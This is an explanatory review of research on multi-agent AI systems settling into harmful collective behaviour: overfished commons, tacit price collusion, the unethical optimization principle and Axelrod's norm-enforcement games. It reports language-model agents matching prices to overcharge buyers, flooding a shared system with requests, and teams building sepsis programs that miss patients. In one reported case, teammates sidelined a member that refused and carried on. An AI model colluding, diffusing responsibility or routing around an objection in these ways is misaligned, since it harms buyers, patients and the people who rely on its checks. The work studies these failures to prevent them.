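# Keeping machines that share environments with people from settling into unethical behaviour

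## Agents, norms and collective harm

Software now sets prices, books travel, writes code and steers cars on people's behalf, increasingly alongside other software doing the same. Researchers in computer science, economics, law and psychology study how such programs behave together and how to keep the results acceptable to the people affected. They worry mainly that even if every program passes its maker's tests, the group can still overcharge customers, or let a dangerous mistake through because each program leaves it to another to catch.

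An *agent* is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues a goal without step-by-step instruction. A robot vacuum cleaner is one example. *Multi-Agent Systems* (Gal and Grosz, 2022) describes the usual model as a cycle in which the agent acts, observes what changed, updates its beliefs and decides what to do next. A *language-model agent* uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to make decisions, and can use tools and exchange messages. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, such as the traveller whose flights it books.

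A *multi-agent system* is several agents whose actions affect each other's results. Automated traffic is an everyday example. The agents need not be a team. Gal and Grosz point out that a self-driving car shares the road with other drivers but doesn't share a destination with them. Such traffic is also a *mixed population*, a group whose members differ in kind, such as people and machines, or agents built on different models.

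### The lake

In a *social dilemma*, each party gains from an act that leaves all of them worse off if everyone does it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone's assistant does it, nobody can book a table.

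*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on a simulated fishing lake, which most of them emptied. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish and is shared by five fishers. Whatever they leave doubles at the end of the month, up to the limit of 100. A later study of the same lake, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), gives next month's stock as the smaller of 100 and 2 × (*S* − *H*), where *S* is this month's stock and *H* is the total catch.

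| Stock at start of month (tons) | All take 10 | One takes 12, four take 10 | All take 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 96 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 88 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 72 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At 10 tons each, the fishers take 50, leave 50 and find 100 again the next month, and they can repeat this indefinitely. At 12 tons each, they take 60 and leave 40, which doubles to 80. They take 60 again, leave 20 and find 40, and in the third month they empty the lake. Each has landed 32 tons, where restraint would have brought 120 in a year. In the middle column, only one fisher takes 2 tons too many each month. That fisher stays ahead of the others for four months, but the lake is still empty by the end of the fifth, because missing fish do not breed. Going back to 10 tons each doesn't repair the damage, because the fishers can take at most half the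 stock without shrinking it. At 80 tons, they must come down to 8 each just to keep the stock from shrinking further.

An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no party gains by changing strategy alone. At a concert where everyone stands, whoever sits down sees nothing, though all would see just as well if everyone sat. The lake has a similar equilibrium, in which each of the five fishers takes a full fifth of whatever is there, starting with 20 tons in the first month. A fisher who leaves 10 of those tons in the water will see them double to 20, but the others will each take a fifth of that, so the fisher gives up 10 tons to get 4 back. This can happen even if none of the five is especially greedy, as long as each expects the others to take their full share.

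Fishing communities often get out of this trap with a *norm*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, required or forbidden, which social sanctions keep in place. A *sanction* is a penalty, such as a fine, a loss of standing or removal from the group. Disapproval can also back a norm, as when people scold someone for jumping a queue. A *convention* needs no penalty, because each person follows it as long as the others do. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic analysis in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Americans driving on the right. Nobody gains by being the one driver on the left. A ten-ton limit needs a norm because people can gain by breaking it.

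### Two sellers

Cooperation has been the remedy so far, but it can also harm people outside the group. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 dollars for a kettle and face 100 buyers willing to pay up to 20. When the prices are equal, the buyers split evenly. If both sellers charge 11 dollars, each earns 50 dollars, and if both charge 18, each earns 400. At 18, either could drop to 17, win all 100 buyers and earn 700, so for the sellers this is a social dilemma much like the lake, with a high price in place of a small catch. If both stay at 18, they have cooperated, and together they are 700 dollars better off than at 11, while the buyers are 700 dollars worse off.

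This is *collusion*, cooperation among some parties at the expense of others who are entitled to their competition, honesty or checking. In *tacit collusion*, the parties cooperate by watching and responding to each other's behaviour, without an expressed agreement, as when two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road match each other's price rises. Language-model agents can do it too. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes selling agents that had no private channel but matched prices to the penny using a public listings board. Telling agents to cooperate is therefore not a general remedy, because patience and a good memory for who cheated would help the sellers collude just as much as they would help the fishers.

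Hammond and colleagues classify failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is failure to cooperate despite having the same goal. In one demonstration, one copy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, was trained on the American rule of pulling right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian rule of pulling left. Although each rule was a good convention, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

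*Conflict* is failure to cooperate when goals differ but overlap. Their definition covers any outcome that could be improved for some party without making another worse off, so it includes the emptied lake as well as lawsuits and wars. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, as with the sellers. The authors expect more capable agents to avoid much miscoordination. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the agents' goals and greater skill may make them worse.

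The treatments can also conflict. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the same foundation, Anderson (2026) warns that agents trained to defer to a group may collude more readily, and that training agents against rivals may teach them to exploit and fight.

### Three routes to a collective wrong

Failures can be sorted by goals or by how they come about. The second approach matters more to anyone trying to catch them.

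Agents may break rules together. If sellers' agents agree on a price floor by private message, they are colluding as a human cartel does, and an investigator who finds the messages has evidence of the agreement.

Acts that are acceptable individually may also add up to harm. Anthropic had agents push jobs through a system with limited bandwidth, and the agents wrote small programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. A single request is harmless enough, but in one run the programs made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

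*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case. The researchers asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment costs 4,000 dollars and discharge 500. The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below 1,000 dollars. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget pays for treating only 14, so no program could meet both goals. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine on the same model, a manager and eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. Part of the explanation was *diffusion of responsibility*, where each member leaves a problem to the others. The coders stuck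 to their own modules and were less likely to check what the whole program did to patients. We usually want agents to stick to their assignments, so there may be no violation in any single coder's record.

Finally, agents may behave differently around each other. This is one form of *drift*, a change in an agent's behaviour over time or in new company while its underlying model stays the same. A careful driver who speeds when everyone else is speeding has drifted. De Marzo and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that agents lean towards what they perceive as the majority view. A few hostile agents could push a population into a bad state that persisted after they stopped. Drift undermines testing because a test of one agent alone doesn't show how it will behave among others.

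Peer influence among agents is also hard to prove. Anderson describes real incidents in which agents justified an attack by noting that their peers were already carrying it out. But the agents who came across those peers were, Anderson adds, probably already looking for a way to cheat, so their peers' example may have given them more of an excuse than a motive.

### Unethical by what standard?

An *unethical outcome* is a result that wrongs people, and a study needs to state the standard it uses to judge this. Researchers use four standards: law, written norms, measured harm and human judgement. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on all four to compare single agents with teams on 12 business tasks, so it is useful for seeing what each standard misses.

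For law, they modelled ten consulting tasks on large enforcement actions by American federal agencies. One asks for ways to raise a regional bank's profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued higher profits through discriminatory lending, and paid 355 million dollars in a settlement. Law has the authority of a public decision, but the researchers admit that enforcement also reflects an agency's budget, its jurisdiction and the politics of the day. The law may also lag behind the technology. Hammond and colleagues note that some collusion between AI systems may not be illegal, partly because it is hard to say that a simple pricing program intended anything.

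Shen and colleagues used the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models as their written norm. A language model scored each proposal from 1 to 7 against eight principles taken from the constitution. This method is precise and repeatable, but it measures obedience to one company's document, and Shen and colleagues say they do not measure ethics more broadly.

On two programming tasks, they measured harm by counting missed sepsis cases and misinformation in a news feed. Counting avoids arguments about wording but misses any harm that nobody thought to count. Piatti and colleagues needed several measures even for a fishing lake, because the fish stock can survive while one fisher takes most of the catch.

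Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, raises the deeper objection that harm alone cannot show that an agent acted wrongly, since a well-behaved system can cause harm by accident and a badly behaved one can fail to cause any. He proposes fixing the standard in advance, as courts do in negligence cases when they consider what a person could have known at the time. That seems right for judging an agent, but the objection applies less to judging an outcome, since the sepsis patients are just as badly off whether or not the agent acted wrongly.

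People rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a single agent or a team had produced them. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the automatic scores (a rank correlation of 0.57), though they showed the same gap between single agents and teams. Human raters can notice a wrong that no rule anticipated, but they judge a written proposal and are seldom the borrowers or patients it would affect.

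Conduct can easily meet some of these standards and fail others. Two sellers who match prices by watching each other may be within the law, and their agents may have followed every written instruction, but the buyers have still lost their 700 dollars.

### From one agent to the group

*Alignment* means trying to make an AI system act according to the values and preferences of its principal. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning agents one by one does not align the group. Part of this claim can be shown without an experiment. Five agents, each perfectly loyal to its own fisher, can empty the lake, because serving separate principals creates a conflict between each fisher's interest and the group's.

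Shen and colleagues have the most direct evidence for the harder claim, which concerns agents trained to behave well towards everyone. In their tests with Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the seven-point ethics scale. Single agents also refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded refusals. The transcripts suggest how a team can get around one member's objections. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, whereas a lone agent's refusal would have ended the job. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, report that changing only the order in which the same agents speak can dramatically change the group's result.

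Großmann shares the conclusion but cautions that none of these studies shows its agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so a team may be exposing faults that its members already had. The gap also varies. In the sepsis task it was about 59 points with Mythos Preview and about 1 point with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues could bring teams back to the single-agent level by giving one member authority over safety and having the manager write a safety specification. The evidence therefore supports a warning that a good result for one agent is weak evidence of how a team of them will behave, though it does not support a law that groups behave worse than their members.

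Some researchers conclude that the group needs a science of its own. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) proposes growing collective behaviour from explicit rules of interaction, to find out which conditions are enough to produce it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, go further and define what they want studied. A valid agent society, in their view, has four properties:

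- **Individualized objectives:** each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against those of the group.
- **Rules and governance:** a platform settles what agents may do and what follows if they break the rules.
- **Autonomy:** the agents themselves make the decisions.
- **Scale and complexity:** a large population interacts over a long time.

Lee and colleagues want researchers to study trade, conflicts of interest, unsafe or unethical conduct, and system-wide outcomes in societies of AI agents. They say no existing system is adequate for this. Social simulations tend to give agents shared goals, and market experiments often have only two sellers. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has enough agents, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the activity comes from them and how much from their owners' prompts. Lee and colleagues also argue that safety should count as a property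 of the institutions agents operate in, which would make rules and incentives as much a part of safety work as training.

The four properties help identify what an experiment leaves out, but they are too narrow to set the boundary for studying harm. They exclude trading programs that follow fixed strategies, any market with two sellers, and the sepsis team, whose coders have no interests of their own. People can lose money or health because of any of these, so the broader term, multi-agent system, is better for studying when groups cause harm.

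## Why harmful behaviour can become stable in theory

People can deplete a lake or pay too much for goods without anyone intending harm. Theorists have three explanations of how programs could produce such outcomes. A program that searches for the highest return may pick an unethical strategy because such strategies often look profitable. Sellers who compete repeatedly may keep prices high because each fears that a cut would start a price war. Prices may also stay high without the threat of a price war, because one seller's program learns from another seller's prices. All three explanations are mathematical arguments, so most objections concern whether the assumptions fit real agents.

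### Searching for the best return

Suppose an insurer asks a program to find the most profitable way to set premiums. The program compares many strategies and picks the one with the highest expected return. Some of them would wrong people. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020), in *An unethical optimization principle*, cite a British newspaper report that several motor insurers quoted appreciably more to an invented driver called Mohammed Smith than to a John Smith who was otherwise identical. They argue that a program that ignores this problem is disproportionately likely to choose an unethical strategy, for which they need three premises:

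- The program picks whichever strategy has the highest apparent return.
- Some share of the strategies, written η, is unethical. The authors define this economically: people who found out might respond with a fine, a boycott or some other penalty, which the program's estimates leave out.
- The unethical strategies have higher apparent returns on average, or more variable ones, or both.

The third premise follows from the assumption that ethical and unethical strategies are equally profitable once all penalties are paid. The program doesn't count the penalties, so it must rate the unethical strategies as more profitable, by the average size of the penalty.

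Their *unethical odds ratio*, Υ, compares the program's choice with a random one. If *p* is the probability that the chosen strategy is unethical, then

Υ = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

A ratio of 1 means the program is no more likely to choose an unethical strategy than a random draw. With a ratio of 10, if 5 per cent of strategies are unethical, the program has a 35 per cent chance of choosing one.

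Suppose 50 of 1,000 strategies are unethical. Returns follow a bell curve, and the unethical strategies return half a standard deviation more on average. This advantage is small, since a randomly chosen unethical strategy would beat a randomly chosen ethical one only about 64 per cent of the time. The table shows how many strategies of each kind to expect above a given return, measured in standard deviations above the ethical average.

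| Return above | Ethical strategies | Unethical strategies | Unethical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 | 34.6 | 7% |
| 1 | 151 | 15.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 21.6 | 3.3 | 13% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 28% |

The best of 1,000 strategies usually lies a little more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, where about one in five strategies is unethical. The exact probability that the best strategy is unethical is 19.6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for one drawn at random, an odds ratio of about 4.6.

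A bell curve has *thin tails*, which means that returns quickly become rarer as they get more extreme. The further out the winner lies, the more a small advantage matters, so searching more strategies makes an unethical winner more likely. With a million strategies and the same 5 per cent share, the chance of an unethical winner is about 35 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the number of strategies grows.

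When returns have *fat tails*, extreme values are more common and lie far apart. The highest return may be two or three standard deviations above the second highest, so an advantage of half a standard deviation seldom changes which comes first. If the 1,000 returns follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has very fat tails, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. In the limit, a higher average has no effect and only extra variability matters. The odds ratio then approaches (1 + γ)^ν, where γ is the extra spread of the unethical returns and ν is smaller for fatter tails. When ν is 7, 5 per cent more spread gives a ratio of 1.4, and 50 per cent more gives 17.

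Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, an earlier version of the paper, simulated searches over 10,000 strategies, a tenth of them unethical. When the unethical strategies had an advantage in returns of half a standard deviation, the search selected one of them 41 per cent of the time if returns followed a bell curve and 20 per cent of the time if they had moderately fat tails. When the unethical returns also had 20 per cent more spread, these figures rose to 87 and 50 per cent.

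The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because much unethical conduct is also bad business. If the 50 unethical strategies returned half a standard deviation *less* on average, the same search would choose one only about 1 per cent of the time, making it safer than a random draw. The principle therefore applies to profitable unethical strategies. Beale and colleagues also call their model "deliberately oversimplified". It treats returns as independent, but real strategies resemble each other, so a search through a thousand near-copies has far fewer than a thousand separate chances to find an extreme return. Their definition of unethical also leaves out any wrong that nobody would ever penalise.

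Still, inspectors can use the argument to decide which strategies to check. In the example, only about 25 strategies are above 2 standard deviations, and these are the ones the program is likely to use. Beale and colleagues recommend this kind of inspection. Ideally, they would also include how ethical each strategy is in the program's objective.

The argument so far covers only one program. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* offers a way to extend it to many. The paper describes competition based on measurable targets, and treats competitive pressure as the counterpart of optimisation pressure. If a thousand firms each adopted one strategy and only the most profitable firm survived, the market would select that firm's strategy, even if no firm had searched for it. This is an analogy, though, and it doesn't explain why a profitable but unethical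 practice would last when rivals could compete it away.

### The threat of a price war

The two kettle sellers from the previous section face that problem. Each kettle costs them 10 dollars, and buyers will pay at most 20. If both sellers charge 20, they split a profit of 1,000 dollars, but in a single round either could charge a cent less and take nearly all of it.

The high price can survive if they meet again. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, work out when. Suppose *n* sellers charge 20 and share the 1,000 dollars equally. If anyone undercuts, all of them drop to cost and earn nothing from then on. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of a dollar earned next period. A seller who keeps to the high price expects

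(1,000 / *n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1,000 / [*n*(1 − δ)].

A seller who undercuts earns about 1,000 dollars once. Keeping to the high price is at least as good when 1 / [*n*(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

| Sellers | Each one's share per period | Lowest δ that holds the price | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 333 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | 250 | 0.75 | 33% |
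| 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 11% |

More sellers make collusion harder because each has a smaller share to protect and can take more from the others by cheating. Unequal shares also make it harder, because a seller with a share *s* of the profit will keep colluding only if δ is at least 1 − *s*. A seller with a tenth of the profit needs a δ of at least 0.9, even against a single rival.

The threat must also be credible, since a price war hurts the sellers who wage it. It is credible in this example because no seller gains by being the only one to abandon the war. When everyone else sells at 10, a seller who charges more sells nothing and one who charges less makes a loss.

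Pricing software can easily meet the requirement for patience. If sellers reset prices every day and the interest rate is 5 per cent a year, δ is about 0.9999, which is enough to sustain high prices among thousands of sellers. Other obstacles matter more. New sellers may enter and undercut everyone, or rivals may fail to notice a price cut. Suppose rivals respond to each round of undercutting only with probability *q*, and the undercutter keeps the whole market until they do. The condition becomes δ ≥ (*n* − 1) / (*n* − 1 + *q*). Two sellers who respond one time in five need a δ of at least 0.83, compared with 0.5 if they always respond, and daily repricing puts δ well above both.

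### The folk theorem

The same condition applies at prices below 20 dollars. At 11 dollars, for example, the sellers have less profit to share, but each also has less to gain by undercutting the others. Every price from 10 to 20 dollars can therefore be an equilibrium for patient sellers.

The *folk theorem* generalises this. If players repeat a game without a known end and are patient enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game delivers any set of average payoffs that some combination of their actions could produce, as long as each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves whatever the others did. Some versions require further technical conditions. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

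By the same reasoning, the threat of punishment can sustain good behaviour, such as a norm against overfishing, but it can equally sustain a rule that favours one fisher over the others. Because the theorem allows so many outcomes, it explains how a harmful one could last but gives no reason to expect that one over another. Ivaldi and colleagues wrote that economic theory "does not predict which of these equilibria will emerge".

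Researchers have since tried to close this gap by studying how agents learn. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) give each agent a belief about how the others behave. The agent acts on this belief for a while, tests it against what the others do, and replaces it if it fails the test. Even if the belief passes, the agent sometimes tries a new one, but less often when it is earning more. The lowest earner is therefore the most likely to disrupt the group's arrangement, so in the long run the group spends most of its time in arrangements where the worst-off agent does as well as possible.

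Wang and Wu apply this to firms that choose how much to produce. If the firms are patient, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, every long-run outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than it would earn under competition. With identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. They call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions. The result holds in a limit where random exploration and testing errors almost vanish, so it doesn't show how long a real market would take to reach such an outcome.

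Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove nearly the opposite for a different kind of agent, one that learns to stop using any action that would have done worse than some particular alternative in almost every past round. They study two sellers in a market where the cheaper one gets more customers but not all of them. The highest price does worse than a lower one whatever the rival charges, so both agents give it up. Once it is gone, the same happens to the next highest price, and so on down. In the long run both sellers almost always stay within two price steps of the competitive level.

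The two results differ largely because Wang and Wu's agents weigh future profits, whereas Nisan and Zerah's agents cannot accept a loss now for a gain later. Agents that use *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error, can accept such a loss, and simulated sellers that use it do collude. A Q-learning seller can learn that a price cut leads to a period of low prices, and so avoid making one.

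### High prices without threats

Economists have often treated a scheme of rewards and punishments as the sign of collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even without threats. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) introduced the problem to a wider audience.

The theorem concerns a market with two sellers and a fixed number of buyers, where the lower price wins every sale. One seller, the learner, uses a *no-regret* algorithm. *Regret* is the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round, given what its rival charged. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does, which is a common standard for a good learning algorithm.

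The rival might instead pick a price at random between 10 and 20 dollars every day, ignoring the learner's prices. If the learner charges 15, it wins on half the days, selling 100 kettles at a profit of 5 dollars each, and so averages 250 dollars a day. It settles at 15 because no other price earns more. At 12 it would win more often but make too little per kettle, and at 18 it would win too rarely. The random seller wins on the other days, at an average price of 12.50, and averages 125 dollars a day. Buyers pay 13.75 on average, although competition would have brought the price down to about 10.

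Neither seller threatens the other. The random seller can't punish anyone because it never reacts, and the learner is only making the best of the prices it faces.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a general version. If the learner uses any no-regret algorithm, and the rival earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers receive a fixed fraction of the monopoly profit. This fraction doesn't shrink as the possible prices become more finely spaced, even though the competitive price then falls towards cost. Their proof uses loose bounds and guarantees the random seller only about 1 per cent of the monopoly profit. But they calculate that with the best fixed mixture of prices, buyers pay about 2/*e*, or 74 per cent, of the monopoly price when costs are zero. For the kettles, the average price would be about 17.40 dollars.

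The rival's best mixture makes a wide range of prices almost equally profitable for the learner, with the highest slightly more profitable. The learner therefore charges that highest price and wins on days when the rival charges even more. The rival wins on the other days, at lower prices, and each earns about 37 per cent of the monopoly profit.

High prices can also be stable when one seller uses a *no-swap-regret* learning algorithm and its rival uses its best fixed mixture of prices. A no-swap-regret algorithm meets a strict standard, which is that it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one price with another, such as charging 14 whenever it had charged 15. Under these conditions, neither seller can gain appreciably by switching to any other algorithm. The rival could undercut the learner for a while, but the learner would adapt and the high prices would disappear. The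 learner's ability to adapt arguably deters undercutting as a threat would, though nobody programmed a threat and the learner would adapt in the same way to any market.

Having only two sellers matters a good deal here. In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) start with *N* programs in a high-price equilibrium and replace one that earns no more than the median with a person who uses a no-regret pricing strategy. The average winning price falls to at most about (1 + ln *N*)/*N* of the maximum, which is 33 per cent with ten sellers and 6 per cent with a hundred. Prices can stay high, however, if the remaining programs adapt to which program has left. The result also assumes that people use no-regret strategies.

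### Whether this counts as collusion

Quanta Magazine explains that American law has long fought price-fixing by banning secret deals. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that courts have read the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, as requiring an express agreement. An investigator who examined the two kettle sellers would find no messages, only code containing a standard learning algorithm and a fixed recipe for drawing prices. A definition of collusion based on retaliation would not cover the sellers either. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

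Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this isn't collusion. Collusion requires both parties to be complicit, he argues, and here the learner is behaving competitively and only the seller with the fixed mixture is not. He adds that a regulator may be unable to tell whether such a seller is manipulating the market or is just bad at setting prices, so rules meant to keep prices competitive must cover both.

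Hartline seems right that this is not collusion, since only one of the two sellers is responding to the other and neither has cooperated. But buyers still pay 3.75 dollars extra per kettle in the random case. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes a wider disagreement in which some researchers call any price above the competitive level collusion, while others reserve the term for conduct by several firms that jointly keeps prices up. A definition based only on prices covers more of the harm, but it can also include innocent sellers. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports one case of high prices without any sign of punishment in simulated electricity markets, and attributes it to market power created by the market's structure.

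A third option is to test each seller's conduct separately. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proposes calling a seller competitive if its swap regret shrinks towards zero. When all sellers meet this standard, the market reaches a competitive outcome. A regulator could estimate this regret from data on prices and sales without seeing the source code. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that such an audit would catch the manipulating seller in the no-threats example, because that seller could have earned more on any day by responding to the learner's price.

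Hartline acknowledges that when the regulator doesn't know a seller's costs, a high price can pass the audit because it looks like the competitive price of a seller with higher costs. A kettle seller who pays 10 dollars and charges 18 may look like an honest one who pays 17.

*The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) warns that stopping programs from learning anything from each other's prices could rule out algorithms that find competitive prices, since they may need some of that information.

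### What the theorems assume about agents

The theorems apply to agents with a fixed goal, and most also require that the agents have steady patience or learn by a definite rule. Language-model agents may not meet these conditions.

In the selection argument, the program chooses the strategy with the highest return, even if it is unethical. A language model trained on ethical principles may reject a strategy that a simple optimiser would choose. Its owner could still weaken or remove this protection, for instance by asking the model for a thousand proposals and keeping the one with the highest expected profit. This would favour any unethical proposals the model had failed to reject.

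In the price-war argument, patience is a number that reflects interest rates and the chance of meeting again. A language model's patience also depends on how its prompt is worded. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, set higher prices when its instructions made it patient and lower prices when they made it short-sighted. The paper contrasts this with Q-learning sellers, which take no instructions in ordinary language. Changing the prompt could therefore move a market across the 1 − 1/*n* threshold even if nothing else changed.

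It is also harder to know why a language model holds its price. Its written reasoning may mention the danger of a price war, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that a correlation between such text and high prices doesn't show that the reasoning caused them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studied markets where sellers used different models, and found one model that anchored the price at a high level. Once the market had settled, that model responded to only about one in five new undercuts by cutting its own price, yet prices stayed high. This doesn't rule out fear of retaliation, since two sellers with a δ above 0.83 could sustain a high price at that response rate if each response started a permanent price war. But a single price cut is a much milder punishment, and the paper suggests that the pattern fits *price leadership*, where one seller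 sets a high price and the others follow a few cents below.

The no-regret results are also hard to apply to language models, because nothing guarantees that a language model's regret will shrink. Collina and colleagues assume instead that AI agents play equilibrium strategies, partly because owners prompt them to seek long-run profit. Owners plausibly do want that profit, but an agent may fail to find the equilibrium.

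More capable agents may be better able to collude. Nisan and Zerah expect that their proof that collusion is impossible will not hold for "sufficiently clever" agents, because such agents can give up a sale today to keep prices high tomorrow. The folk theorem would still apply to them. Language-model agents can also send each other messages, which the sellers in these pricing models cannot, so they may find it easier to settle on one of the many equilibria that the theorem permits.

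## Theories of norms and design that sustain ethical conduct

The threat of punishment can keep kettle prices high or a fishing limit in force, but somebody has to do the punishing, usually to their own disadvantage. A fisher who confronts a neighbour about his catch risks a quarrel, while those who stay out of it benefit just as much from the fuller lake without that risk. Theorists of norms have therefore tried to explain why anyone punishes. Software designers can avoid the question by building penalties into the environment, but they must then decide which conduct to penalise.

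### The cost of punishing

The political scientist Robert Axelrod set out the classic model in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). In his norms game, each of 20 simulated agents gets one chance per round to cheat.

| Event | Effect on the one who acts | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| An agent cheats | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 |
| An agent punishes a cheat | −2 | −9 for the cheat |

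Each chance to cheat comes with a known probability, *S*, that any given agent will see the cheating, and *S* varies at random between 0 and 1. Each agent has two traits, *boldness* and *vengefulness*. It cheats when its boldness is greater than *S*, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes cheating it has seen. After four rounds, the agents with the highest scores leave two copies of themselves, those with the lowest leave none and the rest leave one, with occasional random changes to the traits. Traits that lead to high scores therefore spread without any agent planning ahead.

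Punishment deters cheating well as long as agents keep punishing. If the other 19 agents punish everything they see, a cheat expects to lose 19 × *S* × 9 = 171*S* points. The 3 points gained by cheating outweigh that loss only if *S* is below 3/171, or about 1.8 per cent.

But when an agent cheats at an *S* of 0.5, an average of 9.5 agents see it. Those who punish the cheating lose 2 points each, while those who look away lose nothing and benefit just as much from the deterrence. Looking away therefore scores slightly better, and vengefulness declines over the generations. Once agents punish only 3 per cent of the cheating they see, an agent who cheats at the same *S* gains 3 points and expects to lose about 2.6, so boldness spreads and the norm collapses.

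Punishing is thus a social dilemma of its own. *The Evolution of Norms* asks, "Why, after all, should A punish B for what B did to C?" Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute to it, so people who cooperate but never punish can exploit those who do.

Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each, got three different outcomes, and concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) confirmed this in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* with 1,000 runs of a million generations each, in which the norm almost always collapsed.

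### Punishing those who look away

Axelrod's remedy was a *metanorm*, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. An agent who sees cheating and ignores it may now be punished by each agent who notices, losing 9 points each time, while the punisher loses 2. The chance of being noticed is again *S*.

In the example with *S* at 0.5, looking away still saves 2 points. But 18 other agents might notice, and if all of them are fully vengeful, the expected loss is 18 × 0.5 × 9 = 81 points, so punishing is now much better. Agents also lose almost no points by maintaining this threat as long as it works, because those who always punish give the others no reason to penalise them.

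The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs. Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but when they let the simulation continue, the norm usually collapsed eventually. Once the norm has made boldness very low, agents rarely cheat, so a vengeful agent scores no better than a forgiving one, and vengefulness can drift up or down by chance. If vengefulness is low when a bold agent appears, cheating improves that agent's score and spreads.

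Galan and Izquierdo also varied the settings.

| Change to the metanorms game | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| None | The norm usually collapses, after a long delay |
| Random changes in traits a tenth as frequent | It collapses much sooner |
| Both costs of the metanorm divided by ten | It collapses quickly |
| Gain from cheating raised from 3 to 10 | It survives in almost all runs |
| Copies go to the winners of random pairwise contests | It almost always collapses |

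Dividing the costs by ten is arguably more realistic, because people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting but seldom grumble as much at colleagues who failed to complain. More surprisingly, greater temptation keeps vengefulness high, because it leads to more cheating, which exposes the agents who don't punish. A platform operator might get a similar effect by planting occasional violations to check that agents still report them.

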